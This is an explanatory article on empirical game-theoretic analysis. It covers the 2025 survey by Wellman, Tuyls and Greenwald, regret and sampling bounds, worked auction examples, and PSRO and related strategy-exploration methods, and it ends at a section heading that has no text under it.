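# Empirical game-theoretic analysis: the 2025 survey by Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald and the state of the field

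## The survey and the method it describes

Empirical game-theoretic analysis (EGTA) is a method for studying strategic situations that are too complicated to write down as equations. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, normally starts from a complete table or tree of what each participant can do, what each one knows and what every outcome is worth. Analysts can write one for a card game or a very simplified market, but rarely for a stock exchange with hundreds of traders. In EGTA, the analyst instead writes a computer simulation, runs programmed agents against each other in it, and builds a small game table from their average results. The analyst can then study this table, called the empirical game, with the ordinary tools of game theory.

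*Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2025) surveys the first two decades of work on the method. It was posted to arXiv in March 2024 and published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in February 2025 (volume 82, pages 1017–1076). The survey is an insiders' account, since its three authors helped to build the method and draw heavily on their own groups' work. Michael Wellman's group at the University of Michigan developed much of the method. Amy Greenwald, of Brown University, was publishing game-theoretic studies of automated pricing by 1999 and later co-wrote several of the statistical results in the survey. Karl Tuyls came to the subject through evolutionary models of learning. He worked on the survey at Google DeepMind and had moved to Meta by the time the journal published it.

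The survey's history starts with William Walsh's 2001 PhD dissertation, the earliest published case Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald could find of a game model estimated by simulating rule-of-thumb strategies. Walsh studied how supply chains form when firms bid in an auction for bundles of goods, and looked for approximate equilibria among the simulated bidding rules. He then joined a group at IBM, whose 2002 paper was the first to argue explicitly for equilibrium analysis of simulated games. The work then split into two branches. At Michigan, Wellman's *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2006) set out the strategic-reasoning programme. A series of doctoral students extended it, often using the Trading Agent Competition, a tournament in which research teams entered programs to trade in simulated markets. One of their studies helped explain why the 2003 supply-chain contest repeatedly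 ended in ruinous price cutting. The other branch began with the mathematical discovery that standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and reward, behave much like a biological model of natural selection. Researchers at Maastricht, including Tuyls, used that link to study poker and double auctions. Tuyls and colleagues later used the approach at DeepMind to evaluate programs that played Go, Capture the Flag and StarCraft.

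### Profiles, equilibrium and regret

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every strategy profile, which is a combination of one strategy per player. If players randomise over their strategies, the profile is mixed and its payoffs are averages over the possible draws. In most EGTA studies, each strategy is an entire program. For example, a trading rule that reacts to thousands of price changes during a run counts as one choice, made before the run begins. Treating a program as a single choice keeps the payoff table small but loses the internal structure of play.

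A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Regret measures how far a profile falls short of that. Write σ for the profile, σ₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except player i, Sᵢ for player i's available strategies and uᵢ for player i's payoff. Then:

regretᵢ(σ) = max over s in Sᵢ of uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ)

The first term is the best payoff player i could get by switching strategies while the others keep theirs, and the second is player i's current payoff. The regret of a profile is the largest regret of any player. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium, and a profile with regret of at most ε is an ε-Nash equilibrium.

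Regret suits EGTA because estimated payoffs are never exact, so a study can usually claim only an approximate equilibrium. The maximum in the formula covers only the strategies on the list, so adding a strategy can raise the regret of an existing profile or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. For example, a profile with zero regret among three strategies may have high regret once a fourth is added.

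### The loop and its subproblems

An EGTA study runs as a loop. The analyst starts with a simulator and a few strategies, picks some profiles, and simulates each one many times, because chance in the environment or the strategies makes the results vary. Averaging the results gives a payoff estimate for each profile. The analyst then solves the resulting empirical game and uses the solution to decide whether to take more samples where the estimates are imprecise, simulate profiles that could overturn the solution, or add a new strategy that might beat it. The loop repeats until none of these steps changes the solution or until the computing budget runs out.

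Wellman and colleagues organise the literature by subproblem. The first is estimating the game model, which is difficult mainly because of the number of profiles. The IBM group studied games with up to twenty agents and three strategies. With twenty agents, there are about 3.5 billion ways to assign the strategies. If the agents are interchangeable, only the number playing each strategy matters, and 231 distinct profiles remain. The IBM researchers stored the payoffs in a table with one row per set of counts and called it a heuristic payoff table. For n players and k strategies, it has (n + k − 1)! / (n! (k − 1)!) rows, which still grows quickly when both numbers are large.

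An analyst can also reduce the amount of simulation needed by fitting a statistical model to the simulated profiles and using it to predict the payoffs of the rest, or by shrinking the number of players. In the "deviation-preserving" reduction that Wiedenbeck and Wellman introduced in 2012, each player in the reduced game controls one agent in the full game, and each of the other players represents an equal share of the remaining agents. If a market of 216 traders is reduced to six players, each of the other five stands for 43 traders. The reduction preserves the effect of one trader changing strategy alone, which is what an equilibrium test needs. The approximation can be arbitrarily bad in the worst case, but Brinkman, who used it in 2018 on simulated financial markets of up to 216 agents, found that it added little regret compared with the natural variability of the models.

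Solving an empirical game requires few methods specific to EGTA, because existing game-solving algorithms work on it. Reasoning from incomplete data is more distinctive. To check whether a profile is an equilibrium, the analyst needs only its payoffs and those of the profiles reached when one player deviates. A search method that Jordan, Vorobeychik and Wellman proposed in 2008 exploits this. It keeps a lower bound on the regret of each profile simulated so far, picks the profile with the smallest bound, and simulates one more deviation from it. If the deviating player gains, the bound goes up and the search moves to another profile. The method typically confirms a low-regret profile after simulating a small fraction of the payoff table.

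Analysts need techniques for handling sampling error, and theorems that relate the number of runs to the accuracy of the estimates. One technique is to adjust results for chance events in the simulation. In the Trading Agent Competition's supply-chain game, a single run took seven hours of processor time, and profits rose and fell with randomly drawn customer demand. Analysts estimated how profit depended on demand, then adjusted each result for the demand in that run. This cut the simulation they needed by as much as half.

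The steps described so far take the list of strategies as given. Strategy exploration is the problem of extending that list. The best-known procedure, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), uses reinforcement learning to train each new strategy against a mixture of the existing ones. In the last subproblem, empirical mechanism design, the analyst controls the rules of the game and can, for example, change an auction's reserve price, solve the new empirical game, and compare the outcomes. The simulator can be of almost any kind, and *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) adds language models to the combination of simulation and game-theoretic analysis.

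### Three bidders and three goods

The survey's running example is an auction small enough to follow by hand. Three bidders compete for three goods, which are sold one at a time. In each round they submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins the good and pays that bid. Bidders know what the goods are worth to themselves but not to their rivals, and they learn something about the outcome after each round. A bidder's payoff is the value of the goods won minus the money paid. A full strategy specifies a bid for every possible set of values and history of earlier rounds. Nobody can solve this game exactly except in carefully chosen special cases.

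Wellman and colleagues therefore restrict the bidders to a simple rule. Before each round, a bidder calculates the marginal value of the next good, which is how much it would add to the value of the goods already won if the bidder won nothing afterwards. The bidder then offers a fixed fraction of that marginal value, either 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. A bidder who uses a lower fraction wins less often but earns more from each win.

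Three bidders choosing among three fractions have 27 possible assignments, but the bidders are interchangeable, so there are only ten distinct profiles. Simulating each profile 10,000 times took 100,000 runs in total. Each row of the table below fixes the fractions two bidders use and shows what the third would earn from each fraction.

| The two rivals bid | Payoff from bidding 0.3 | Payoff from bidding 0.5 | Payoff from bidding 0.7 |
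|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 51.5 | 44.2 | 28.9 |
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 27.0 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 39.8 | 37.6 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 28.0 | 29.9 | 22.0 |

If everyone bids 0.3, each bidder earns 51.5. A bidder who switches alone earns 44.2 at 0.5 and 28.9 at 0.7. Nobody gains by switching, so the first row is enough to prove that this profile is a Nash equilibrium for this table. If everyone bids 0.7, each earns 22.0. A bidder who switches alone earns 29.9 at 0.5 and 28.0 at 0.3, so the regret is 29.9 − 22.0 = 7.9. In every other profile, too, some bidder can gain by switching, so everyone bidding 0.3 is the only equilibrium without randomising.

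That uniqueness depends on a small difference in estimated payoffs. When everyone bids 0.5, each bidder earns 36.8, but a bidder who alone switches to 0.3 earns 36.9, so the profile is not an equilibrium. The difference is only 0.1, and the estimates are rounded to the nearest tenth. A slightly different batch of simulations could have produced a second equilibrium, in which the bidders earn nearly a third less than in the first.

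The same table shows how a learned model can fill gaps. Suppose one bidder tries 0.4 while the other two stay at 0.3. Averaging that bidder's payoffs at 0.3 and 0.5 predicts 47.85. Wellman and colleagues got 50.48 when they ran the simulations, so the estimate was about 2.6 points too low. Both figures are below 51.5, so in this case the equilibrium holds with either one.

For larger games, where reading the table by eye is hopeless, many EGTA studies search for equilibria with replicator dynamics, the model of natural selection behind the evolutionary branch of the field. Imagine a large population in which some share of agents uses each strategy. Strategies that earn more than the population average grow and the others shrink. In discrete steps the rule is:

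new share of s = old share of s × [1 + α × (payoff of s − average payoff)]

where α is a small positive number that sets the speed. Start with a third of the population on each fraction. A bidder at 0.3 then meets nine equally likely ordered pairs of rivals. Going through the table, the payoffs are 51.5 once, 44.7 twice, 39.8 twice, 36.9 once, 32.0 twice and 28.0 once, which average 38.8. The same sum gives 37.2 for 0.5 and 25.5 for 0.7, and the population average is 33.8. With α at 0.01, one step moves the shares from a third each to 35.0%, 34.4% and 30.6%.

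At first, the share of players using 0.5 grows almost as much as the share using 0.3, because 0.5 does well against high bidders. But 0.7 earns less than 0.5 against every pair of rivals, so its share falls to zero. Once 0.7 is gone, 0.3 earns more than 0.5 against any remaining rivals, and after repeated steps everyone uses 0.3.

Replicator dynamics can cycle without settling, although any stable point it converges to is a Nash equilibrium. In games with several equilibria, which one it finds can depend on the starting point. The survey illustrates this with two friends who want to attend a concert together but disagree about whether to hear Bach or Stravinsky. Going to either concert together is a stable equilibrium, but the dynamics moves away from the third equilibrium, in which each friend randomises. Analysts therefore usually run the procedure from many starting points and keep a second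 algorithm as a backup.

### From the empirical game to a class of situations

The calculation ends at 0.3, and strictly, that result holds only for the table above. Using it to draw conclusions about auctions means reasoning across a series of games that differ from one another, and Wellman and colleagues name these games.

The nearest is the true game, which has the same three bidding fractions but exact payoffs instead of averages. It differs from the empirical game only by sampling error. That error could explain the difference between 36.8 and 36.9, and more simulation would settle whether it does. Statistical theory can also give the probability of a given error.

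The base game is larger than this restricted game and contains every strategy the simulator admits. A bidder in the base game could hold back in the first round to see how rivals behave, or take account of goods still to come, which the fixed-fraction rule ignores. The answer is incomplete even within that rule, because the winning fraction was the lowest on the list and the table has no entry for a bidder who offers 0.2. More samples of the ten profiles would not help, since the missing strategies do not appear in them. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald say that strong theory connecting equilibria of a restricted game to those of the base game is generally lacking, except in the limit, and that confidence has to come from experiments.

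The base game is also an approximation, in this case of the underlying game, the real situation being simulated. Its accuracy depends on the programmer's choices, such as how the simulation draws the bidders' values, what it reveals after each round, and which features of a real sale it leaves out. No calculation inside the simulator can show that one of those choices is wrong.

Even then, analysts are seldom interested in a single game. They want to know about a class of situations, such as sequential auctions in general, and Wellman and colleagues present a more precise account of that step as a goal for future research. They regard the later steps of the inference, which generalize beyond the restricted strategies, as the least understood. In their own example, the equilibrium of the three-bidder auction is no longer an equilibrium with five bidders. The survey's partial payoff table for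 the five-bidder version shows that each bidder earns 37.6 when all five bid 0.3, but one who switches to 0.5 earns 39.2, which gives a regret of 1.6.

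## What has been proved about games estimated from samples

Sampling error makes the empirical game differ from the true game, and it is the only source of error in the inference that standard statistics can bound. The bound cannot guarantee that the two games have the same equilibria, because a tiny change in one payoff can create or destroy an equilibrium. The three-bidder auction, for example, was within 0.1 of having a second equilibrium. Researchers have therefore proved results about approximate equilibria instead.

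### From payoff errors to regret

An empirical game is an ε-uniform approximation of the true game if every estimated payoff, for every player in every profile, lies within ε of its exact value. Regret is a difference between two payoffs, so if each is wrong by at most ε, the regret is wrong by at most 2ε. An equilibrium of the true game has zero regret there, so it has regret of at most 2ε in the empirical game. Any profile with regret of at most 2ε in the empirical game has, by the same step, regret of at most 4ε in the true game. Write E₂ε for the set of profiles with regret up to 2ε, and so on. Then:

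E₀(true game) ⊆ E₂ε(empirical game) ⊆ E₄ε(true game)

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The result also covers mixed profiles, since an average of payoffs that are each within ε is itself within ε.

If an analyst lists every profile with estimated regret of at most 2ε, the list therefore includes every true equilibrium, and no profile on it has true regret above 4ε. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, call these two properties perfect recall and approximately perfect precision. An exact equilibrium of the empirical game has true regret of at most 2ε.

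According to the estimates, a bidder who leaves the all-0.3 profile in the three-bidder auction loses at least 7.3, so that profile is an exact equilibrium of the true game as long as every estimated payoff is within 3.65 of its true value. The all-0.5 profile has an estimated regret of 0.1, so it could be an equilibrium of the true game even if every estimated payoff is within 0.05 of its true value.

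In *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games*, Cousins, Mishra and colleagues (2022) proved a similar result beyond equilibria, for any property that changes by no more than a fixed multiple of the payoff error. The multiple is two for regret and one for the average payoff across players, so an analyst can estimate average welfare more tightly than regret from the same data. The geometric mean of the payoffs, another common measure of welfare, has no such multiple because it changes very steeply when a player's payoff is near zero.

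### How many runs a guarantee takes

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random quantities, gives a number of runs that is enough for a uniform approximation:

m ≥ c² ln(2|Γ|/δ) / (2ε²)

Here m is the number of samples per profile, c is the width of the range of possible payoffs in a single run, and |Γ| is the number of payoffs to estimate. The tolerance ε is the largest acceptable error, and δ is the accepted probability that at least one estimate is off by more than ε. For a game with c = 28, four distinct payoffs, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, the logarithm is ln(160), or about 5.08. The formula then gives 784 × 5.08 / 2, or about 1,990 samples per profile.

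Halving ε quadruples that number. The size of the game matters much less because it enters only through the logarithm. With a million payoffs instead of four, each profile needs about 6,900 samples. The total number of samples still grows with the number of profiles, since the analyst has to sample every profile that often.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the payoffs and so allows for the most variable payoffs that range permits. Bennett's inequality also uses the variance, a measure of how much results scatter around their average. If v is the largest variance of any payoff in the game, it requires

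m ≥ 2 ln(2|Γ|/δ) × (c/(3ε) + v/ε²)

In the same example v is 13.7, and the number of samples required drops from 1,990 to about 234. The reduction depends on the game. If the variance is 196, the largest possible with a range of 28, Bennett's formula requires about 2,080 samples, slightly more than Hoeffding's. Analysts rarely know the variance beforehand, so Cousins and colleagues derived a version that uses an estimate from the samples.

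Both formulas give every profile the same number of runs. Progressive sampling algorithms work in batches and stop sampling, or prune, some profiles early. Cousins and colleagues prune a payoff once its error bound falls below ε, which happens soonest for payoffs that vary little between runs. Regret pruning instead drops a profile once a player would clearly gain by switching strategies, because such a profile is very unlikely to be an equilibrium.

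*Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald, 2022) showed with a small counterexample that the original guarantee for regret pruning was wrong. A player has two strategies worth exactly 2 and 1, the opponent has only one strategy, and ε is 0.2. After an early batch of samples, the worse strategy's value is estimated at 1.45, and the algorithm stops sampling it because the other looks clearly better. After a later batch, the better strategy's value is estimated at 1.8. The worse strategy now has an estimated regret of 0.35, within the 2ε limit of 0.4, but its true regret is 1, above the 4ε limit of 0.8. Every estimate stayed within its error bound, so unlucky sampling does not explain the failure.

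Mishra and colleagues repaired the guarantee by requiring stronger evidence of high regret before sampling stops. One version also covers equilibria in which players randomise. In some experiments, the corrected algorithms found equilibria of similar quality with up to 50% fewer simulation queries than a method that prunes only well-estimated payoffs.

### How loose the guarantees are

Wellman and colleagues test the theory on an auction with two bidders, two goods and two bidding fractions, 0.3 and 0.7. This game, with a payoff range of 28 and a variance of 13.7, is small enough to work out exactly. They estimate it from only 20 samples per profile. With so few samples, the Bennett bound guarantees with 95% probability only that every estimated payoff is within about 5.63 of its true value. By the containment result, an equilibrium of the empirical game could then have a regret of up to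 about 11.3 in the true game.

The empirical game has one symmetric equilibrium, in which each bidder uses 0.3 with probability 0.35 and 0.7 otherwise. This equilibrium has a regret of 0.01 in the true game.

Bootstrapping gives a more realistic estimate from the same data. For each entry in a new payoff table, the analyst draws 20 results at random, with replacement, from the 20 already simulated, and then recalculates the regret of the chosen profile. Repeating this many times gives a spread of regrets that estimates the spread fresh simulations would have produced.

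In the two-bidder auction, 50 resampled tables gave a mean regret of 0.24, a median of 0.16 and a 95% level of 0.72. All three overestimate the true regret, but by far less than the guarantee does. Wiedenbeck and colleagues, who proposed the technique for EGTA in 2014, found that bootstrapped regret often matched the true regret well. It is still an estimate without a guarantee, because a rare, very large payoff that never came up in the original 20 runs cannot appear in the resampled ones.

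The theoretical bounds are loose partly because they must hold for any distribution of payoffs within the stated range and variance. They also depend on the largest error in the payoff table, even if it is in an entry that does not affect the equilibrium.

### When some profiles are missing

In large games, analysts cannot simulate every profile even once. A separate group of theorems counts how many profiles an algorithm has to evaluate, on the simplifying assumption that one evaluation reveals the exact payoffs. Fearnley, Gairing and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries*, introduced this line of work. One of their results covers two-player games with |S| strategies per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. A simple algorithm always finds a profile with regret of at most 0.5 after 2|S| − 1 evaluations:

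1. Pick any strategy for player 1 and call it a.
2. Evaluate a against all |S| strategies of player 2, and call the one that pays player 2 best b.
3. Evaluate player 1's other |S| − 1 strategies against b, and call player 1's best reply r.
4. Have player 1 play a or r with equal probability, and have player 2 always play b.

Player 1's strategy r is the best reply to b, so player 1 has regret only when playing a, which happens half the time. Player 2's strategy b is the best reply to a, so player 2 has regret only when player 1 plays r, which happens the other half. That regret is at most 1, the full range of payoffs, so each player's average regret is at most 0.5.

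With 100 strategies per player, the algorithm needs to evaluate 199 of the 10,000 profiles. But a regret of 0.5 is half the payoff range, which is too much for most purposes. Fearnley and Savani (2013), in *Finding Approximate Nash Equilibria of Bimatrix Games via Payoff Queries*, proved that to guarantee a regret below 0.5, an algorithm that makes no random choices must evaluate a share of the profiles that does not shrink as the game grows. For a regret of 0.4, that share is at least 5%. Algorithms that choose profiles partly at random can reach a regret of about 0.38 with far fewer evaluations.

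Finding an exact equilibrium can require evaluating every strategy profile. Fearnley and colleagues prove this with an enlarged game of matching pennies, in which one player wins if both choose the same strategy and the other wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players randomise evenly over all their strategies, and this would no longer be an equilibrium if any single payoff changed. This is a worst case, and the search methods described earlier usually need far fewer evaluations.

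### Simulating only the payoffs that matter

*Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) reduces the sampling needed to estimate equilibria in games between an attacker and a defender of a network, where estimating each payoff takes many runs of a slow simulator. Its method simulates a small part of the payoff table and predicts the rest with a model trained on every payoff measured so far. It runs most of its simulations on entries that the estimated equilibrium depends on and for which the model's predictions are uncertain.

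They justify this with a sharper version of the 2ε result. The defender's regret depends on payoff errors only against attacker strategies played in equilibrium, and the same holds with the roles reversed. If each side has 21 strategies and plays two of them in equilibrium, only 80 of the 441 entries can affect either player's regret. If each side plays 12, the number rises to 360, so few entries can be ignored.

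In tests on artificial games whose strategy lists grew over twelve rounds, the method used 256 simulation runs, about a third of the 784 needed to simulate every new entry. In a game with smooth, predictable payoffs, its final regret was 0.024 of the payoff range, against 0.036 with full simulation, but the difference was not statistically significant. In Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing soldiers between battlefields, its regret was higher, at 0.082 against 0.045 with full simulation.

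The method reached its lowest regret on two cyber-defence simulators after simulating one of the 11 or 13 payoffs still missing. One of these simulators models a network of language-model agents exposed to malicious instructions. Both tests used only six or seven strategies per side. On a third simulator, every method that simulated new payoffs did equally well.

The pruning algorithms did badly in the same comparison. One published schedule starts with 294 samples per entry, while Lanier and colleagues allowed about ten entry evaluations per round. With so few evaluations, none of the algorithms pruned anything. The 50% saving that Mishra and colleagues report therefore applies to analysts who can already sample the whole table many times.

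The new error bounds are four to six times tighter than the 2ε bound, but calculating them requires the true payoffs, so they are useful only in test games. Lanier and colleagues also give a certificate that can be calculated from simulated payoffs alone, but it needs many simulation runs to be tight. With 30 strategies per side and noise of a tenth of the payoff range, sampling error adds about half the payoff range to the certificate at four runs per entry. Reducing that to 0.05 of the range takes about 512 runs per entry.

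### When the data are fixed

Sometimes researchers have only recordings of past play and no simulator. In a large game, the recordings almost never cover all the deviations needed to test whether a profile is an equilibrium. Nguyen and Wellman (2026), in *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore aim only to choose, among profiles that look like equilibria, one that is likely to have low regret in the true game.

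The procedure trains several neural networks on the recordings to imitate the game, and treats disagreement between them as a sign that the data are thin. It then generates new strategies inside this learned imitation, penalizing those that enter poorly recorded situations or leave opponents' possible deviations poorly recorded. A cautious solver compares optimistic and pessimistic payoff estimates to pick the mixture of opponents for the next round of training.

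Nguyen and Wellman tested the method on a bargaining game in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a pool of items. With 2,000 recorded games of random play, the method's average regret was 1.66, against 3.28 for an existing method without such caution and 2.83 for a variant that partly copied the recorded behaviour. With only 500 random games, the copying variant did better than the new method, with a regret of 3.85 against 4.23. Copying did poorly when the recordings came from several equilibria, because a mixture of equilibria need not be an equilibrium.

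More cautious training made the estimated payoffs more accurate, but moderate caution gave the lowest regret. Very cautious training kept to well-recorded situations and missed valuable strategies. Accurate payoffs are therefore not enough if the game leaves out good strategies. The evidence comes from a single bargaining game. To measure regret, Nguyen and Wellman had to return to the real simulator and train new opponents there, which an analyst with only recordings cannot do.

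The sampling theorems have no equivalent of that last check, since they measure regret only over the strategies already in the table. Cousins and colleagues say that their learning method applies only to finite strategy sets. Even when ε is zero, a strategy left out of the table could beat the equilibrium by a wide margin.

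## Benchmark experiments on generating new strategies

The analyst adds strategies to the table from the base game, which usually contains far too many to try, so it matters which ones are added first. Wellman and colleagues illustrate this with a symmetric two-player game with four strategies. The table shows one player's payoffs.

| Own strategy | Rival plays 1 | Rival plays 2 | Rival plays 3 | Rival plays 4 |
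|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

Suppose the analyst adds the strategies in numerical order. With only strategy 1 available, both players use it and earn 1. Either could earn 4 in the base game by switching to strategy 4, so the regret is 3. When strategy 2 is added, both players switch to it and earn 2, but switching to strategy 4 would now earn 6, so the regret rises to 4. Adding strategy 3 raises it to 8 − 3 = 5, and it falls to zero only when strategy 4 is added. The solution has zero regret within the restricted game at every step, so the analyst cannot tell from the table that regret in the base game is rising.

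The analyst can instead add whichever of the four strategies earns the most against strategy 1, which is strategy 4. Both players then switch to it, and the search ends after this one addition because neither can do better.

### Double oracle

Double oracle is a procedure built on that question. McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced it in 2003 for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, but it can also be used on other games. The "oracle" is any method that finds a best response, a strategy that gets the highest payoff against given opponent strategies.

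1. Start with one or a few strategies for each player.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the game restricted to those strategies.
3. For each player, search the whole base game for a best response to that equilibrium.
4. If no player gains from the best response, stop. Otherwise add the new strategies and return to step 2.

Step 4 connects the restricted game to the base game. If the search in step 3 is exact and finds no gain, the equilibrium holds against every strategy the simulator allows. In large games, exact search is impossible, so a learning algorithm searches for the best response and may miss an improvement that exists.

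The usual measure of progress in zero-sum games is exploitability, which is how much a worst-case opponent can win. Even with an exact oracle, exploitability can stay the same until the last step. For example, suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 1 and the only initial strategy is rock. The best response is paper, which is also the equilibrium choice once both are available. The best response to paper is scissors, and with all three the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. Exploitability is 1 for rock, still 1 for paper, and 0 for the final mixture.

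### Policy-space response oracles

PSRO, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, runs this loop with deep reinforcement learning as the oracle. Each strategy is a policy, usually a neural network that turns what a player observes into an action. In every round, PSRO uses the estimated payoff table to pick a mixture of the existing policies and trains a new policy for each player against opponents drawn from that mixture. It then simulates the new policies against the old ones to extend the table.

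The idea had precursors in EGTA. In 2009 Schvartzman and Wellman used an older form of reinforcement learning as the oracle in simulated trading, and the learned strategies outperformed hand-written ones.

Each round takes a lot of computation. In a two-player game with ten policies per player, adding one to each side creates 21 new profiles to simulate, on top of the training. In *Simulation-Free PSRO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that game simulation takes up most of PSRO's running time and proposed a variant that does without it.

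PSRO's main innovation was to let the analyst choose the meta-strategy solver, the rule that picks the training mixture. A solver that returns a Nash equilibrium reproduces double oracle. One that gives every past policy equal weight reproduces fictitious play, a 1951 method in which players respond to the average of their opponents' past play. One that returns only the latest policy gives self-play, which in rock-paper-scissors cycles endlessly from rock to paper to scissors.

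Lanctot and colleagues argued that training against the Nash equilibrium makes policies overfit. A policy that the equilibrium never uses does not appear in training, so the new policy may do badly against it. Their solver, projected replicator dynamics, gives every existing policy at least a small probability. It also limits how much the mixture can change between rounds, so that a new policy is less likely to discard what the previous one learned. Jordan and colleagues had already found evidence against relying on the equilibrium in 2010, when even adding random strategies could substantially speed up the search in a simple auction.

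### Which solver to use

No solver that uses only the payoffs in the current table can be efficient in every game. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that for any such solver and any number of strategies, there is a game in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches it only after adding every strategy. The result holds even with a perfect oracle. In some of these games, the equilibrium uses only a few strategies. If it uses three out of 100, a bad solver may need 99 rounds, while a solver given the whole game needs at most five. Nobody has the second kind of solver in practice, because the search would be unnecessary if the whole game were known.

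Some solvers therefore use information from the base game. One option is to train against the mixture of existing strategies that has the lowest regret in the base game. In two-player zero-sum games, this guarantees that exploitability never rises from one round to the next. But other solvers sometimes did better when Wang, Ma and Wellman tested it in 2022. Wang and Wellman later proposed a more robust compromise, which accepts some regret within the table in return for less regret in the base game.

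Zhang and colleagues change the search objective. Their method trains several candidate policies against different mixtures, estimates how exploitable the best mixture would be with each candidate added to the set, and keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate. In several two-player zero-sum games, this gave lower exploitability than earlier versions of PSRO, with fewer added policies.

Another choice is how much weight to give a new strategy. Online double oracle adjusts its mixture gradually during play, but resets all the weights to equal whenever it adds a strategy. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) instead gives the new strategy the weight it would have earned had it been there from the start. Calculating this weight takes only one evaluation against the opponent's average past play. If two existing strategies have weights of 2 and 1 and the new one's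 is 3, the new probabilities are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, whereas a reset would make each 1/3. With a suitable discount on past results, the method substantially reduced exploitability in matrix games, poker and the card-bidding game Goofspiel. Its convergence theorem covers only deviations to strategies already found, so the theorem does not bound regret in the base game.

Solvers are hard to compare fairly because a solver can both guide the search and pick the final mixture that the researcher scores. Suppose one run uses Nash for both purposes and another uses equal weights for both. The second run's average still includes weak early policies, which lower its score even if another mixture of its strategies would be excellent. Wang, Ma and Wellman therefore proposed that researchers score every set of strategies with the same evaluation solver, which some earlier comparisons had not done. Wellman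 and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows which solver is best for a given game.

### The challenge from policy-gradient methods

All these solvers are based on the assumption that building a set of best responses is worthwhile. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, tested that assumption by comparing such solvers with simpler policy-gradient methods. A policy-gradient method trains one network by raising the probability of actions that led to higher payoffs than expected. Researchers had largely dismissed these methods for games with hidden information, because in self-play they can cycle between strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had tuned them badly.

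Rudolph and colleagues used five two-player zero-sum games. One was liar's dice with two five-sided dice per player. The others were versions of tic-tac-toe and the connection game Hex, played on a three-by-three board where players cannot see each other's pieces. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn. The five games have between 6 million and 27 million information states (situations a player can tell apart), compared with 936 in Leduc poker, the most common benchmark for PSRO. The researchers wrote software that calculates exact exploitability in all five games, so they did not have to rely on trained opponents to find weaknesses.

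The study compared three policy-gradient methods with PSRO and three other specialised algorithms. In the tuning stage, it ran each algorithm with 50 settings per game, three times per setting, for a total of 5,250 runs. It then ran the five best settings for each algorithm and game ten more times each, adding 1,750 runs. Every run lasted 10 million steps.

None of the specialised algorithms outperformed the policy-gradient methods, and PSRO was mostly far behind. An exploitability of 1 means a perfect opponent wins every game. PSRO's median exploitability across its 50 settings was 0.99 or higher in all four board games, and only its best tenth got below about 0.72 to 0.80, depending on the game. In a separate check, magnetic mirror descent, a policy-gradient method, had an approximate exploitability of 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt dark Hex. PSRO did find an equilibrium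 in some runs of ordinary dark Hex, the only one of the five games in which the first player can always win.

Training each PSRO policy for longer did not help. When Rudolph and colleagues raised the range of training episodes twentyfold, exploitability in the best tenth of settings in abrupt dark Hex began at 0.93 instead of 0.75. Longer training means that fewer policies can be trained in a fixed number of steps. Poor training only partly explains why methods in this family are slow. Even with exact best responses, fictitious play still had an exploitability of 0.29 in abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe after 512 iterations, compared with 0.0004 for the best regret-minimising method.

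The tuning results also suggest why policy-gradient methods had looked weak before. They did best with a bonus for random play between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01.

Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of the five games are similar, that they tested only the original PSRO and not its many later variants, and that all the algorithms might have kept improving after 10 million steps. Zhang and colleagues report gains over other versions of PSRO, which do not show that PSRO can outperform policy-gradient methods. Still, a researcher who wants only a strong strategy for a two-player zero-sum game now has good reason to try a tuned policy-gradient method first.

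EGTA usually has other aims. Many of its applications are general-sum games such as markets, in which players can gain or lose together. Low exploitability is not enough in these games, because they may have several equilibria with very different outcomes. Self-play produces only a policy, while PSRO also produces a payoff table that an analyst can search for other equilibria or use to see which strategies survive in competition. The experiments of Rudolph and colleagues did not test either of these advantages.

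The model can also be a tree that keeps part of the order of moves. A Nash equilibrium may rest on threats that a player would not carry out. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules these out by requiring play to be an equilibrium in every self-contained later part of the game as well. A payoff table cannot express this requirement. Konicki and colleagues used subgame-perfect equilibria as training targets in 2025. Work in 2026 studied perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which also requires players' beliefs about hidden information to fit the strategies in use.

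### Solvers discovered by a language model

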